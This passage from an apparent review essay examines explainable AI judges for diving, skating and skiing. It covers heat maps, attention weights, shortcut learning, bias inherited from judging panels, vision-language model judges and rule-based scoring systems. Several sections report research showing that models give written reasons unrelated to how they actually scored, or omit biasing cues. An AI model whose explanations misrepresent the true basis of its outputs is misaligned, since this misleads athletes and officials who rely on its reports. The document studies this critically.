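Many of these methods are feature attributions, which give each part of the input an importance value that can be shown as a heat map over the image. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. For a model that computed 3a + 0.5b, the gradients would be 3 for a and 0.5 for b. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, and Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and straightening a gymnast's knee would change thousands of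 pixels at once.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a heat map depends on the model. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. Faithful maps should change greatly in both cases, and maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, barely changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without any training.

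An edge detector would draw the same glowing outline of a gymnast in mid-air, so the outline isn't good evidence that the model responds to her body, even though it looks convincing.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object. A method that fails the original tests can therefore still be useful for some tasks.

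A newer experiment gives more reason to doubt that heat maps can reveal whether a model relies on the wrong thing. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful clue. The networks used it, and their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was no longer informative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a second version, half of each animal's pictures had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

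Clark and colleagues then tried five attribution methods on all the networks. The watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance, even when the network had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. In a comparison of the first two versions, whether the watermark had been a useful clue explained only 2% to 3%. They didn't test Grad-CAM or video scoring, but a heat map that highlights a sponsor's logo beside the diving board may be weak evidence that the logo affected the score.

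Some heat maps do better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them made the network's confidence fall about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. The maps also lost their shape when the researchers randomised the network's weights. But each cell of the maps covered 16 by 16 pixels, too coarse to separate the fingers. If a camera films a gymnast from across an arena, her whole knee might fit into one cell.

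A supplier that calls its heat maps faithful should say which test they passed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The results of tests that delete pixels also depend on the size of the deleted patches and on what replaces them, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026).

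Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where the relevant pixels are. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with a photograph of a husky, where the map of evidence for "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "flute". *FineSkiing* (2025) presents heat maps as a sign that its scoring model focuses on the athlete and the course. This offers some reassurance that the model isn't relying on the crowd, but a map could highlight a skier's posture in the same way whether the posture raised or lowered her score.

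Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. This claim seems too strong. A coach who says "your knees were bent" leaves out almost everything about the routine, but the remark can still be true. The argument works better against explanations that come from a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matches the original's score 90% of the time, an athlete can't tell whether her score is among the other 10%.

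Rudin proposes that deployers not use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this proposal. Her evidence that interpretable models can match a black box's accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as a defendant's age and number of past crimes. Matching it on raw video is harder, though in sport developers can at least start from a written rubric.

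### Attention weights

Many newer scoring models use attention, a mechanism that gives each part of the input a weight between 0 and 1 and combines the parts using those weights. The weights don't necessarily show which moments mattered to the score, though they are easy to read that way because they add up to 1.

Dong and colleagues found that attention weights can fail completely as an explanation of scores in long videos. Their model had internal slots, each meant to represent a different part of the routine, and an attention map of how the slots related to one another. After several rounds of training, the model began to bypass this step, a problem they call temporal skipping. The map became nearly uniform and every clip ended up with the same weight, so anyone reading the weights would have concluded that a fall and a pause mattered equally.

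They added a term to the loss that keeps this map consistent with a second one, which records how the slots match the clips. On rhythmic gymnastics, the average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.807, and further changes brought it to 0.842. The more readable model was also more accurate here, which is some evidence that readability doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

Dong and colleagues' system also gives each clip a weight and a score, multiplies the two and adds up the results. The breakdown is faithful in the sense that these numbers produce the total. The researchers interpret the weight as difficulty and the score as quality, but the loss never compares the weights with official difficulty values. Suppose a routine has two clips with equal weights of 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The total is 0.70. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 also give 0.70, but they would suggest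 to the gymnast that the first clip was harder than the second and that both were performed less well. Training on many routines narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't guarantee that a weight represents difficulty. The paper leaves methods for evaluating the system's interpretability to future work.

Han and colleagues face a similar difficulty with their diving model, which divides a dive into forward, twist and entry stages and lets each stage attend only to itself and earlier ones. They acknowledge that a low weight between twist and entry could mean either that a poor twist barely affects the entry or that the model has missed the connection. A diver would practise different things depending on which was true. The restriction to earlier stages respects the order of events but doesn't establish that a bad twist caused a bad entry, although they describe the attention as causal.

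### Shortcuts

A network can reduce its error by using anything in the video that correlates with high scores, including things unrelated to the performance. Researchers call relying on those unrelated things shortcut learning. For example, if major finals have better camera positions as well as better divers, the network could learn to give higher scores to dives filmed from those positions.

Han and colleagues name the background, the audience and the lighting as possible sources of misleading patterns. Their system compares each dive with an example dive with a known score, so a shared pool or camera angle could also distort the comparison. They built a module to separate useful from misleading background. But their model raised the best previous correlation only from 0.9435 to 0.9447, and a gain that small doesn't show whether they removed any shortcuts. A better test would be to put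 the same diver in front of a different crowd and see whether the score changed.

They also suggest that some background, such as the audience's reaction, is useful for assessing the dive. Including it may well bring the model's scores closer to the panel's. But a diver who lost a medal because the crowd preferred someone else would have good reason to complain, even if the model was more accurate on average.

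The most blatant shortcut a model could take is to read the score off the screen. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *X-AQA*, found that some broadcast videos in two widely used collections show the score. In rhythmic gymnastics, the score panel appears at the bottom of the picture near the end of the routine, and in figure skating it appears in the upper left during the programme. They wrote software to find the panels and blur them before training. Dong and colleagues used the same gymnastics collection and don't describe any masking. Their model may still not have read the scores, since a feature extractor trained on everyday actions may not pick up small digits, but a buyer should ask what was visible in the test videos.

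### Inheriting the panel's bias

Even when a video is clean, its label comes from human judges. Li and colleagues call treating expert scores as the truth a simplifying assumption. If a panel's mark is the true quality plus a bias and some random error, training to minimise squared error moves the network's prediction towards the average mark for performances it represents similarly. Averaging largely cancels the random errors but leaves any bias that panels share.

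Suppose panels give home gymnasts 0.1 too much, and one routine in five is by a home gymnast. If a flag on the leotard identifies her, the model can best match the panels' scores by adding the extra 0.1 to hers. If nothing in the video distinguishes her, the model adds 0.02 to everyone's score, which doesn't affect the ranking. Developers can therefore reduce some biases by hiding flags and captions, but they can't easily hide a gymnast's build or skin colour.

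Combining the judges' marks only partly removes their biases. Ding and colleagues train on the median of seven judges' marks for each dive, but a median, like discarding extreme marks, leaves in any preference that most of the judges share. Testing against other panels won't reveal the problem, because a model that reproduces the bias will agree with them better. Collins and Evans wanted line-calling machines to keep people's systematic errors on purpose, but a model trained on panel scores keeps them without anyone having chosen which ones.

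### Can a vision-language model judge a dive?

Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in words, appear to make scores easier to explain. An official can give such a model the rubric and ask it for both a score and a reason.

In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 without extra training. They used three collections of exercises and two of Olympic sports, and masked the scoreboards in the skating videos. For the exercises, they measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each possible answer so that a model gains nothing by always giving the most common answer.

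| Task | Material | Guessing | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about body position | 1,812 still images | 43% | 45–60% |
| Decide whether an exercise follows a guideline | 913 videos | 50% | 52–57% |
| Detect errors in squats and overhead presses | 563 videos | 50% | 51–56% |
| Grade skating elements | 500 clips | correlation of 0 | 0.20–0.28 |
| Give an execution mark for a dive | 353 videos | correlation of 0 | 0.06–0.26 |

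On the dives, three of the five models made larger errors than they would have by giving every dive the average mark. Gemini, the best at still images, had the weakest correlation for diving.

The models tended to label an exercise correct whatever the video showed. Their answers to the exercise questions also shifted when Monte e Freitas and colleagues reworded the same information to describe a fault instead of a correct position. Wording affected the numerical scores for diving and skating much less.

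In a test designed to get around these biases, the models saw two performances and had to pick the better one. They picked the better dive 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did considerably better when the two scores were far apart, but people most need a judge in close contests.

The researchers also replaced the athletes with moving stick figures, and the correlations for diving and skating fell to roughly zero. They attribute the drop to the models' difficulty in interpreting such complex movements from a skeleton alone. Some of the weak correlation on the original videos may also have come from cues other than the body's movement, such as the splash or the venue. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

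More recent models are better. Ding and colleagues tested models on a mixture of sports, exercise, rehabilitation and other skills. GPT-6.1 Sol reached a correlation of 0.465 without special training, and their own much smaller model, trained on 40,163 examples, reached 0.607. On collections left out of its training, however, their model's correlation fell to 0.244, below the 0.315 of the best general model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

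Specialist models still score diving more accurately. Ding and colleagues report 0.886 for their model, which can also describe a dive in words, and cite about 0.96 for the best specialist. A federation that chose the model with descriptions would currently get less accurate scores.

### Is the written reason the real one?

A more accurate model could still give false reasons for its scores. Ding and colleagues train their diving model to produce an execution mark followed by a comment. The model generates text from left to right, so the mark is fixed before the comment begins. In one example, it gives a dive 5.5 and comments that the diver was short of vertical and made slightly too big a splash. Those faults may have influenced the mark, but the comment can't be a record of reasoning that led to the mark.

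The model learned to write these comments from broadcast commentary, so it learned what a commentator would say about a dive. Commentators don't know exactly why each judge gave a 7.5 or how the network computed its mark. Ding and colleagues assess the written feedback by its similarity to reference texts, so a plausible comment can do well even if it doesn't reflect how the network computed the mark.

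One possible remedy is to have the model write out its reasoning before it gives a score, so that the reasoning can affect the result. When Monte e Freitas and colleagues read such chains of thought, they often found general expectations instead of observations of the performance. One model wrote, "Considering the Olympics, the execution is likely high." This is a bad reason for a score, but because the account is accurate, it would help an official decide whether to trust the mark.

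A model's written explanation often omits an improper reason for its score. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, examined how vision-language models respond to biasing cues in text or images. The models, even those built for reasoning, rarely mentioned subtle image cues in their reasoning compared with cues in the text. A scoring model could likewise be influenced by the venue and then give a sensible explanation that mentions only the diver's legs. The researchers also found that some models reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to another answer, which they suggest could be a warning sign of bias.

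Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, also point out that a model can reach the right answer through steps that misdescribe the image, and that tests of final answers miss this. A diver might receive a fair 7.0 with an explanation that criticizes her for bending her knees when she didn't, and she would then spend training time on a fault she doesn't have.

People's explanations aren't perfectly reliable either, but they may be more reliable than a model's. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tested whether people and vision-language models followed the rules they had stated for naming colours. The people generally did, but the models didn't. Judging a dive in two seconds is much harder than naming a colour, so the result may not apply to a panel of diving judges.

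The best way to check a model's written reason for a score is to change what the reason refers to and see whether the score changes. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the visual and written steps in models' reasoning and measured how much the answers changed. They concluded that the visual steps were often not faithful, and attributed this to training that rewarded models for including images in their reasoning without checking whether the images were right. An official could run a similar test on a model that scores diving. If the model gives the splash as the reason for a low mark, she can have the splash edited out and run the model on the new video. If the mark stays the same, the splash was probably not the reason. A change in the mark would be weaker evidence that it was, since traces of the editing might have caused the change.

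## Building a judge whose score can be traced to the rules

An official can trace a score if she can work back from the total to the marks that make it up, from each mark to a rule, and from each rule to something in the video. End-to-end models don't contain these intermediate steps, so developers who want traceable scores have to choose and build them.

### What developers have to decide

Developers first decide which parts of the rubric to encode. Software can measure whether a diver's feet are together, but it is much less clear how it would measure the overall impression of a dive. The machine can't deduct for anything the developers leave out, so this choice can change what the sport rewards.

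Next they decide what to measure. To check a rule about straight knees, the software needs the angle at the knee, which it calculates from the positions of the hip, knee and ankle. One camera gives these positions in only two dimensions, so legs that are spread sideways can look closed when filmed from the side.

They also have to divide the performance into parts, because the same posture can be right in one part and wrong in another. For example, a bent knee is a fault in a pike but not in a tuck.

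The next step is to turn the measurements into marks. If the rubric gives a threshold, the program can apply it. If the rubric gives only a maximum deduction for a fault, the developers have to invent a scale or learn one from judges' past scores.

Finally, the designers decide what to show people as the reason for a score. The reason may be the marks that the system added up to get the total, so changing a mark changes the total. Or a separate part of the system may generate the reason without using it to calculate the score, so the reason can be wrong even when the score is right.

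Two systems from 2023 and 2024 established this approach for judged sports. *A Decade of Action Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey that one of their developers co-wrote, presents both as representative of explainable scoring.

### A dive scored by written rules

*Hierarchical NeuroSymbolic Approach for Comprehensive and Explainable Action Quality Assessment* (Okamoto and Parmar, 2024) describes a system for judging platform diving. It is neuro-symbolic, meaning that neural networks extract facts from the video and explicit rules are then applied to those facts. The networks find the edge of the platform, the splash and the diver's joints in each frame, and short Python programs apply the rules. One author, who has more than ten years' experience in diving, wrote the rules to match USA Diving's course for judges, and seven other experts checked them.

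A program counts somersaults by following a line from the diver's pelvis to her chest. The line points up when she stands on the platform, and the program adds half a somersault each time the line swings most of the way from up to down or from down to up. Another program counts twists by following the line between her hips. This line looks shortest when she is side-on to the camera and longest when she faces it or faces away, so she has made half a twist each time the line lengthens and shortens again.

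The system then divides the dive into take-off, somersault, twist and entry. For instance, it counts a frame as part of the somersault if the angle at the hip is below 80° and the diver still has somersaults to complete. Each phase has its own checks, and the system skips the check for straight knees if the diver is in a tuck.

The system rates nine aspects of a dive, eight of them from 0 to 10. In one of Okamoto and Parmar's examples, a diver received 0.1 for the height of her jump, 0.9 for the tightness of her somersault, 3.9 for keeping her feet together, 4.8 for entering vertically, 5.9 for the splash, 6.0 for a straight twist, 7.8 for straight knees and 9.5 for a straight body at entry. She received "Good" for the ninth aspect, her distance from the platform.

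The eight numbers add up to 38.9. If "Good" counts as 10, the sum is 48.9, and dividing by nine gives 5.4, the score the system reported. An end-to-end model called C3D-MTL gave the same dive 7.8. Okamoto and Parmar think the small splash mostly influenced that score and the model failed to account for the low jump and loose pike.

The diver also gets a written report. A program picks a prepared sentence for each aspect and fills in the measurement, so she would read that her jump was "a bit low" and see the frame in which she was highest. The system averages the numbers in the report to get her score, so the reasons she sees are the actual basis for it. The report doesn't tell her that "Good" is worth 10, which is a small, avoidable omission.

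The link to the official rules is weaker than the link to the measurements. The eight numbers are percentiles divided by ten. A 0.1 for height means that about 99% of the platform dives in the comparison group, which came from Olympic and world championship semi-finals and finals, had a higher jump. A diver who was average in every respect for an Olympic final would get about 5, although a panel would probably give her more. Her score would also depend on how other people had dived. Okamoto and Parmar chose percentiles because a fixed scale would have required value judgements about how many points to deduct for each fault. Percentiles are useful in training, but scoring a competition requires those judgements.

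The system gives all nine aspects equal weight, which is also a choice. The judges' course instead weights each phase of a dive equally. Three of the system's aspects concern the entry and two concern the take-off, so the entry counts for more than the take-off in its score.

### What the diving experts agreed with

The system is good at recognising what the diver did. On a standard collection of dives, it correctly identified the direction of rotation 99.4% of the time, the number of somersaults 97.3% of the time and the number of twists 93.3% of the time. C3D-MTL was slightly worse on all three. The system was far better than a neural model at finding where each phase began and ended, scoring 77.2 against 34.3 on a strict measure of overlap.

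Okamoto and Parmar tested their system's quality scores by showing 50 randomly chosen dives to each of six experts, who included trained judges, divers and coaches, and asking whether they agreed with the scores. The experts agreed with the overall score 92.5% of the time and with the scores for individual aspects 90.5% to 100% of the time. Okamoto and Parmar didn't compare the system's scores with judging panels' marks, because they consider those marks biased and expected the system to differ from them.

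This is a lenient test because the experts could only agree or disagree, and it is easier to accept a plausible score than to arrive at the same score independently. If the experts had marked the dives before seeing the system's scores, the comparison would have shown how far their scores were from the system's.

The experts also chose the system over C3D-MTL in 96.1% of comparisons. But they were comparing a detailed report with a score alone, so we can't tell whether they preferred the system's score or its report. A better experiment would compare the two systems' scores without a report, and also attach a convincing report to some wrong scores to see whether the experts noticed.

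### A skating programme scored from its score sheet

IRIS, the earlier system by Matsuyama and colleagues, uses the figure skating score sheet as its rubric. Like human judges, it receives the list of planned elements in advance. Viktoria Helgesson's 2014 short programme, for example, had three jumping elements, three spins and a step sequence.

A network labels each half-second of video as a jump, spin, step sequence or transition. It tends to find too many segments, so for a programme like Helgesson's the software would keep the three longest jumps, the three longest spins and the longest step sequence, and treat everything else as transitions. Another network predicts a grade of execution for each element, and the software adds it to the element's base value. If the network predicted −1.00 for her triple toe loop, which had a base value of 4.10, the jump would score 3.10. A third network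 predicts the five programme component marks from the whole video. The total is the sum of the element scores and the component marks.

IRIS calculates the total from the displayed marks, but a neural network produces each mark without an explanation. An IRIS score is therefore only as traceable as one on an ordinary score sheet.

Matsuyama and colleagues tested the system on ten people from skating clubs in Japan, with 2 to 13 years' experience. Each watched two programmes and saw first the score alone, then the list of elements, then the timeline of segments and finally all the marks. On a seven-point scale centred on zero, they rated their understanding of the system at −0.85 with the score alone and 1.05 with everything. Their agreement with the score averaged 1.05 and didn't differ between the versions.

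So the explanation made skaters feel they understood the score better, but it didn't make them agree with it more. The order was the same for everyone, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer with the system. The researchers also conclude that the skaters trusted the system more, but the questions they list asked about agreement, understanding and usefulness, not directly about trust.

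Some skaters misunderstood the system. One assumed from the score alone that it was counting rotations, which it wasn't. Another was so impressed by the timeline that she concluded IRIS could also judge footwork, when it had only shown that it could tell a step sequence from a jump or a spin. Other skaters used the detail to question the system's output, noticing segments that started or ended at the wrong time and arguing that particular jumps deserved higher or lower scores.

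### Reasons that produce the score and reasons that accompany it

Later developers tried to go beyond the score sheet and say what was good or bad about each element. Rai and Kovashka do this for skating by comparing each element with written criteria such as "fall during jump". A network turns the element into a vector, o, and a text model turns each criterion into another vector, r. The predicted grade is

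GOE = 6σ(Σ s × cos(o, r)) − 3,

where s is the number of points attached to a criterion, cos measures how closely two vectors align, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The result lies between −3 and +3, the scale in use when the skaters competed. For example, suppose an element aligns 0.6 with a criterion worth +0.5 and 0.4 with one worth −2. The sum is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the grade is −0.73.

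The video affects the grade only through the criteria, but it is less clear that the criteria describe what the skater did. A skater either fell or didn't, so an official couldn't check an alignment of 0.4 with "fall". Rai and Kovashka also had no records of which criteria the judges had applied. In pretraining, they assumed that highly graded elements matched positive criteria and badly graded ones matched negative criteria. The network could therefore learn to associate a bad jump with a fall even if the skater stayed on her feet.

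The system's attention may also peak on the wrong element. Rai and Kovashka marked the start and end of 56 elements and checked where the network's attention peaked for each one. In their final version, the peak fell within some element 59% of the time, but within the right one for only one of the 56 (1.8%). Attention weights are imperfect evidence, but a skater who read that her third element had a poor landing would have good reason to doubt that the comment was based on that element. Even an explanation that accurately reflected the calculation could misdescribe her programme.

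*FineSkiing* addresses the shortage of records with 550 clips of aerial skiing, in which athletes perform somersaults and twists off a ramp. Annotators labelled each clip with separate scores for take-off, form in the air and landing, and marked every deduction and when it occurred. Judges qualified for the Olympics checked the labels. The accompanying model predicts a score for each of the three stages and adds them to get the total.

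The model receives a list of the deductions possible in each stage, which helps it predict the score, but its output doesn't show which ones it applied. An athlete would learn that she lost most of her points in the air, but not that she started a twist too early. The labels make it possible to train a model that also outputs the deductions, and to check whether they are right.

A written explanation can be less closely connected to the score, even though it looks more informative. *Explainable Action Form Assessment by Exploiting Multimodal Chain-of-Thoughts Reasoning* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether someone is doing a gym or martial arts exercise correctly and writes a paragraph about it. The system passes the same video features to two components, one that gives the verdict and one that writes the text, and nothing in the design forces the text to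 agree with the verdict.

One of their examples shows a seated cable row done badly. In one part of the reference explanation, the fault is that the person pulls the cable to the lower ribs or upper abdomen, but in the corresponding part of the system's text, the fault is the width of the grip.

The training explanations were also written to fit known verdicts, by a vision-language model that received each video with the label "standard" or "non-standard". Eight human experts then reviewed the texts and corrected them where necessary. Their review should have removed many false statements, but the system still learned to justify known verdicts rather than to reach verdicts by reasoning.

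*HieroAction* (2025) connects scores and explanations more closely by having one vision-language model write the name, score and explanation of each part of a movement. But the output format suggests that the model writes each score before its explanation, as the diving model did, so the score would still not be based on the explanation.

Teng, Xi and Yuan (2026), in *Latent Visual Diffusion Reasoning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, try to make a model learn its reasoning steps instead of following written rules. Their network summarises its assessment in a vector, which it refines from frame to frame. During training, it learns to move this vector towards one that represents an expert's commentary. A final layer converts the vector into a score. A search program then looks for which of the elbow, shoulder, hip and knee joints best explain each step.

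The displayed joints accompany the score, and the system can produce a score without running the search that selects them. Scoring takes 0.006 seconds per frame without the search and at least 0.048 with it. But Teng and colleagues tested whether the joints mattered. When they hid the selected joints, the system's F1 score for detecting elbow errors in an overhead press, which balances missed errors against false alarms, fell from 0.818 to 0.282. Hiding the other joints had no effect. The difference was much smaller for soccer, basketball and climbing.

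This is better evidence than most heat maps have, but like them it doesn't show what was wrong with the elbow or how many points the athlete lost for it. One expert also reviewed the selected joints in 50 soccer and basketball videos and rated 86% of them correct. That rating reflects only whether the joints made sense to look at, because the expert couldn't tell whether the network had relied on them.

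### Does traceability cost accuracy?

The published results don't support the common assumption that a system has to give up some accuracy to explain its judgments. The first four rows below give Spearman correlations with human scores, and the last gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| System | Task | Result | Best earlier or rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS (Matsuyama and colleagues) | Total score, 30 skating programmes | 0.829 | 0.615 |
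| Rai and Kovashka | Technical score, 100 skating programmes | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| *FineSkiing* | Total score, 110 aerial skiing clips | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Teng and colleagues | Skill in soccer, basketball and climbing | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qi and colleagues | Correct or incorrect exercise | 81.8% | 81.4% |

All five match or beat their rivals, but some had more information. IRIS received the base values from the official score sheets. In Helgesson's programme, these totalled 26.23 points, close to her technical score of 26.49, because her good and bad grades nearly cancelled out. A system that added up the base values and ignored the video would have been off by only 0.26 points.

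Rai and Kovashka measured how much this helps. On their skating videos, the base values from the score sheets had a correlation of 0.91 with the technical score without any video analysis, which is higher than their own system's result. These base values include downgrades, which nobody knows before the performance, so Rai and Kovashka used only the standard value of each planned element. The sum of those values alone had a correlation of 0.76, still higher than the best earlier model's.

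In a fairer comparison, without base values, IRIS reached 0.617, almost the same as the best end-to-end model. When Rai and Kovashka gave an earlier model the standard base values, it rose from 0.69 to 0.77, which halved their own system's lead. The large gains therefore come mostly from information in the rubric, but there is still no sign of a loss in accuracy.

Some of the structure seems to help by itself. Dividing the programme into elements raised IRIS from 0.428 to 0.617 without base values, although IRIS needed the list of elements to do this. The skiing model fell from 0.927 to 0.908 when its developers removed the division into stages. Rai and Kovashka found that their system's squared error rose from 10.68 to 14.68 when it could apply criteria for spins to jumps.

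The diving system, the most thoroughly traceable, is missing from the table because its developers didn't compare its scores with a panel's. It would probably do badly in that comparison. In their three published examples, C3D-MTL gave scores of 9.7, 7.8 and 3.4, while the rules gave 5.7, 5.4 and 6.4, so the third dive ranked last under C3D-MTL but first under the rules. These examples were meant to illustrate disagreement, and they don't show how often it happens.

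The third diver did almost everything well but over-rotated and made a large splash. A coach who saw the system's reports told Okamoto and Parmar that panels put too much weight on the entry, often giving 3.5 to 4 to a dive spoiled only by a mistimed entry. If the coach is right, a low correlation with panels' scores would partly be a strength of the system. But a federation that adopted it would change who wins as well as explain the scores.

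### Labour, vague rules and artistry

A traceable judge needs more human work than an end-to-end model, which can learn from videos and official scores alone. For the diving system, Okamoto and Parmar trained the detectors on 2,772 annotated images of platforms, divers and splashes, and the joint-finding network on another 5,570. This meant they didn't need any labelled dives to teach the system to count somersaults. For IRIS, researchers marked when every element in 150 programmes began and ended. The clips in *FineSkiing* last about 70 minutes in total, but annotators had to find and time every deduction in them.

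Developers can skip this work, but the explanation may suffer. Rai and Kovashka trained their system without marking any elements, and they think this is why it had trouble matching elements to the right parts of the video.

Even with enough labour, some rules aren't precise enough to program. Under the aerial skiing rules that *FineSkiing* reproduces, a deviation from the required body position is minor if it is less than 45°, medium if it is "approximately 45°" and major if it is more. A human judge can work with that, but a program needs an exact cutoff to classify 43° as minor or medium. The rules also let judges deduct up to 25% of the form points for a minor break, up to 50% for a medium one and up to 100% for a major one. These ranges overlap, so a 20% deduction would be allowed for any of the three.

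Developers can pick exact numbers, but that means writing rules the sport never adopted. They can instead train a network to copy how judges have used their discretion, but this again makes the score hard to trace to the rules and reproduces any bias in the judges' marks. It would be better for the federation to set the numbers itself. That might also make human judges more consistent, although it would take away discretion they may need for unusual cases.

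Artistry is even harder to score. Rai and Kovashka leave out the programme components and score only technical elements. IRIS predicts the components, but its correlation is 0.621, compared with 0.880 for the technical score, and it gives no reason for any mark. One skater said of the component marks, "I wonder how it is determined." Another found the differences between the marks disconcerting and didn't think a person would have given them.

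Matsuyama and colleagues suggest that future systems could use Laban Movement Analysis, a method of describing movement by body, effort, shape and space. This would give skaters words for what the machine measured. But it wouldn't show that having more of a measured quality makes a performance better, and a skater who moved abruptly to suit abrupt music might lose marks for it.

### When a traceable judge is wrong

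Measurement errors are a main cause of the diving system's wrong scores. Okamoto and Parmar report that their software has trouble finding joints in blurred images and when the diver is halfway under water. Both are common in diving, and the second happens during the entry, when the system has to check whether the diver's body is straight and vertical. In most cases where experts preferred the end-to-end score, the software had misplaced joints in some frames.

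One such error can affect several marks. The system divides the area of the splash by the square of the diver's apparent torso length to allow for the camera's distance. If it measures her torso as 10% too short, the splash comes out 23% too large. It also uses torso length to scale the height of her jump and her distance from the platform. Her report would give precise-looking numbers for all three, with no indication that they shared an error.

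Small measurement errors matter most near a threshold. On the take-off scale in *FineSkiing*, a leg angle of 30° scores 0.8 and one of 40° scores 0.7, each with a margin of 5°. If an athlete's true angle is 33° and the software measures 37°, she loses 0.1, which lowers her score by half a point on a jump with a difficulty of 5.0.

Developers can also encode a rule wrongly. The diving system's supplement defines the bend of the knee as the angle between the lines from the knee to the hip and from the knee to the ankle, and states that an angle closer to 0° is better. But in a straight leg these lines point in opposite directions, so the angle is 180°. A program that followed the rule as written would reward divers for bending their knees. The actual program may well be correct, since the diving experts agreed with all of its knee scores. The rule for body position, as described, can return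 tuck, pike or free, but not straight, so the system would call a straight dive without twists a pike.

Omitting a rule can be more serious than a slip. A judge who spoke to Okamoto and Parmar had signalled at a national championship that a diver came dangerously close to the platform, which lowers the maximum award from 10 to 2. The diver lost a place at the world championships, and the judge faced a backlash from the diver's coaches, teammates and family. The judge hoped that the system would take over such decisions. It measures the distance, but it averages the result with the other eight aspects instead of capping the score. Even if "too close" counted as 0, a dive that averaged 8.0 on everything else would still score 7.1.

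Traceability makes these errors possible to find, though it doesn't prevent them. A reader with a protractor can discover the mistake about knees without running the system, and a coach who knows the safety rule can see that the formula leaves it out. But to find a misplaced joint, the official needs to see the joints drawn on the frame the system measured, because a sentence that gives the angle to the nearest degree doesn't show where the system placed them.

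## Do explanations make people accept automated decisions?

The ten skaters who tried Matsuyama and colleagues' system felt they understood a score better once they saw the marks behind it, but they didn't agree with it any more than before. In larger experiments, mostly on automated decisions about loans and jobs, explanations also usually make people feel better informed but do less to make a decision seem fair. They can also lead people to follow a machine when it is wrong.

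### The average effect on trust

The broadest estimate comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 90 studies. Atf and Lewis selected these from 1,305 records they found by searching three databases for work from 2017 to 2024. The pooled correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

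If this correlation came entirely from experiments with two equal-sized groups, only one of which received explanations, average trust would be about 0.4 standard deviations higher in the group with explanations. A randomly chosen person from that group would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

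The results also vary more between studies than chance would produce. Atf and Lewis's figures imply that the true correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.095 across settings, so it would be between 0 and 0.4 in most of them. A federation can't tell from the average how strong the correlation would be for its own automated judge.

The pooled figure is also weak evidence that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect on trust. Atf and Lewis also report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, and it is unclear how those studies contributed to a correlation.

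Experiments can test whether explanations affect trust by varying the explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated visualisations of an AI system's decisions with and without a language model's written explanation. The explanations raised average trust by 0.255. The paper attributes 0.239 of this increase to people feeling that they understood the system better, and the remaining 0.016 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the same people rated both trust and understanding, so simply liking the explained version more could have raised both ratings.

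People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't, like the skater who wrongly concluded from a timeline that IRIS could judge footwork.

Explanations don't always change trust measurably. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) compared plain warning labels with labels that included an explanation, and trust didn't differ significantly between them (p = 0.33). If the explanations had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three.

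### Feeling informed and feeling fairly treated

Besides procedural justice, which many experimenters call procedural fairness, researchers measure distributive and informational fairness. Distributive fairness is whether the person deserved the result, and informational fairness is whether they received adequate and honest reasons for it.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people recruited online about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had used an algorithm to reject a loan request. About half saw how much each piece of information, such as income, had counted for or against Kim, and what changes would have led to approval. The others saw only a list of the information the bank had requested. The researchers also varied whether an employee checked decisions the algorithm was unsure about, whether Kim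 could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

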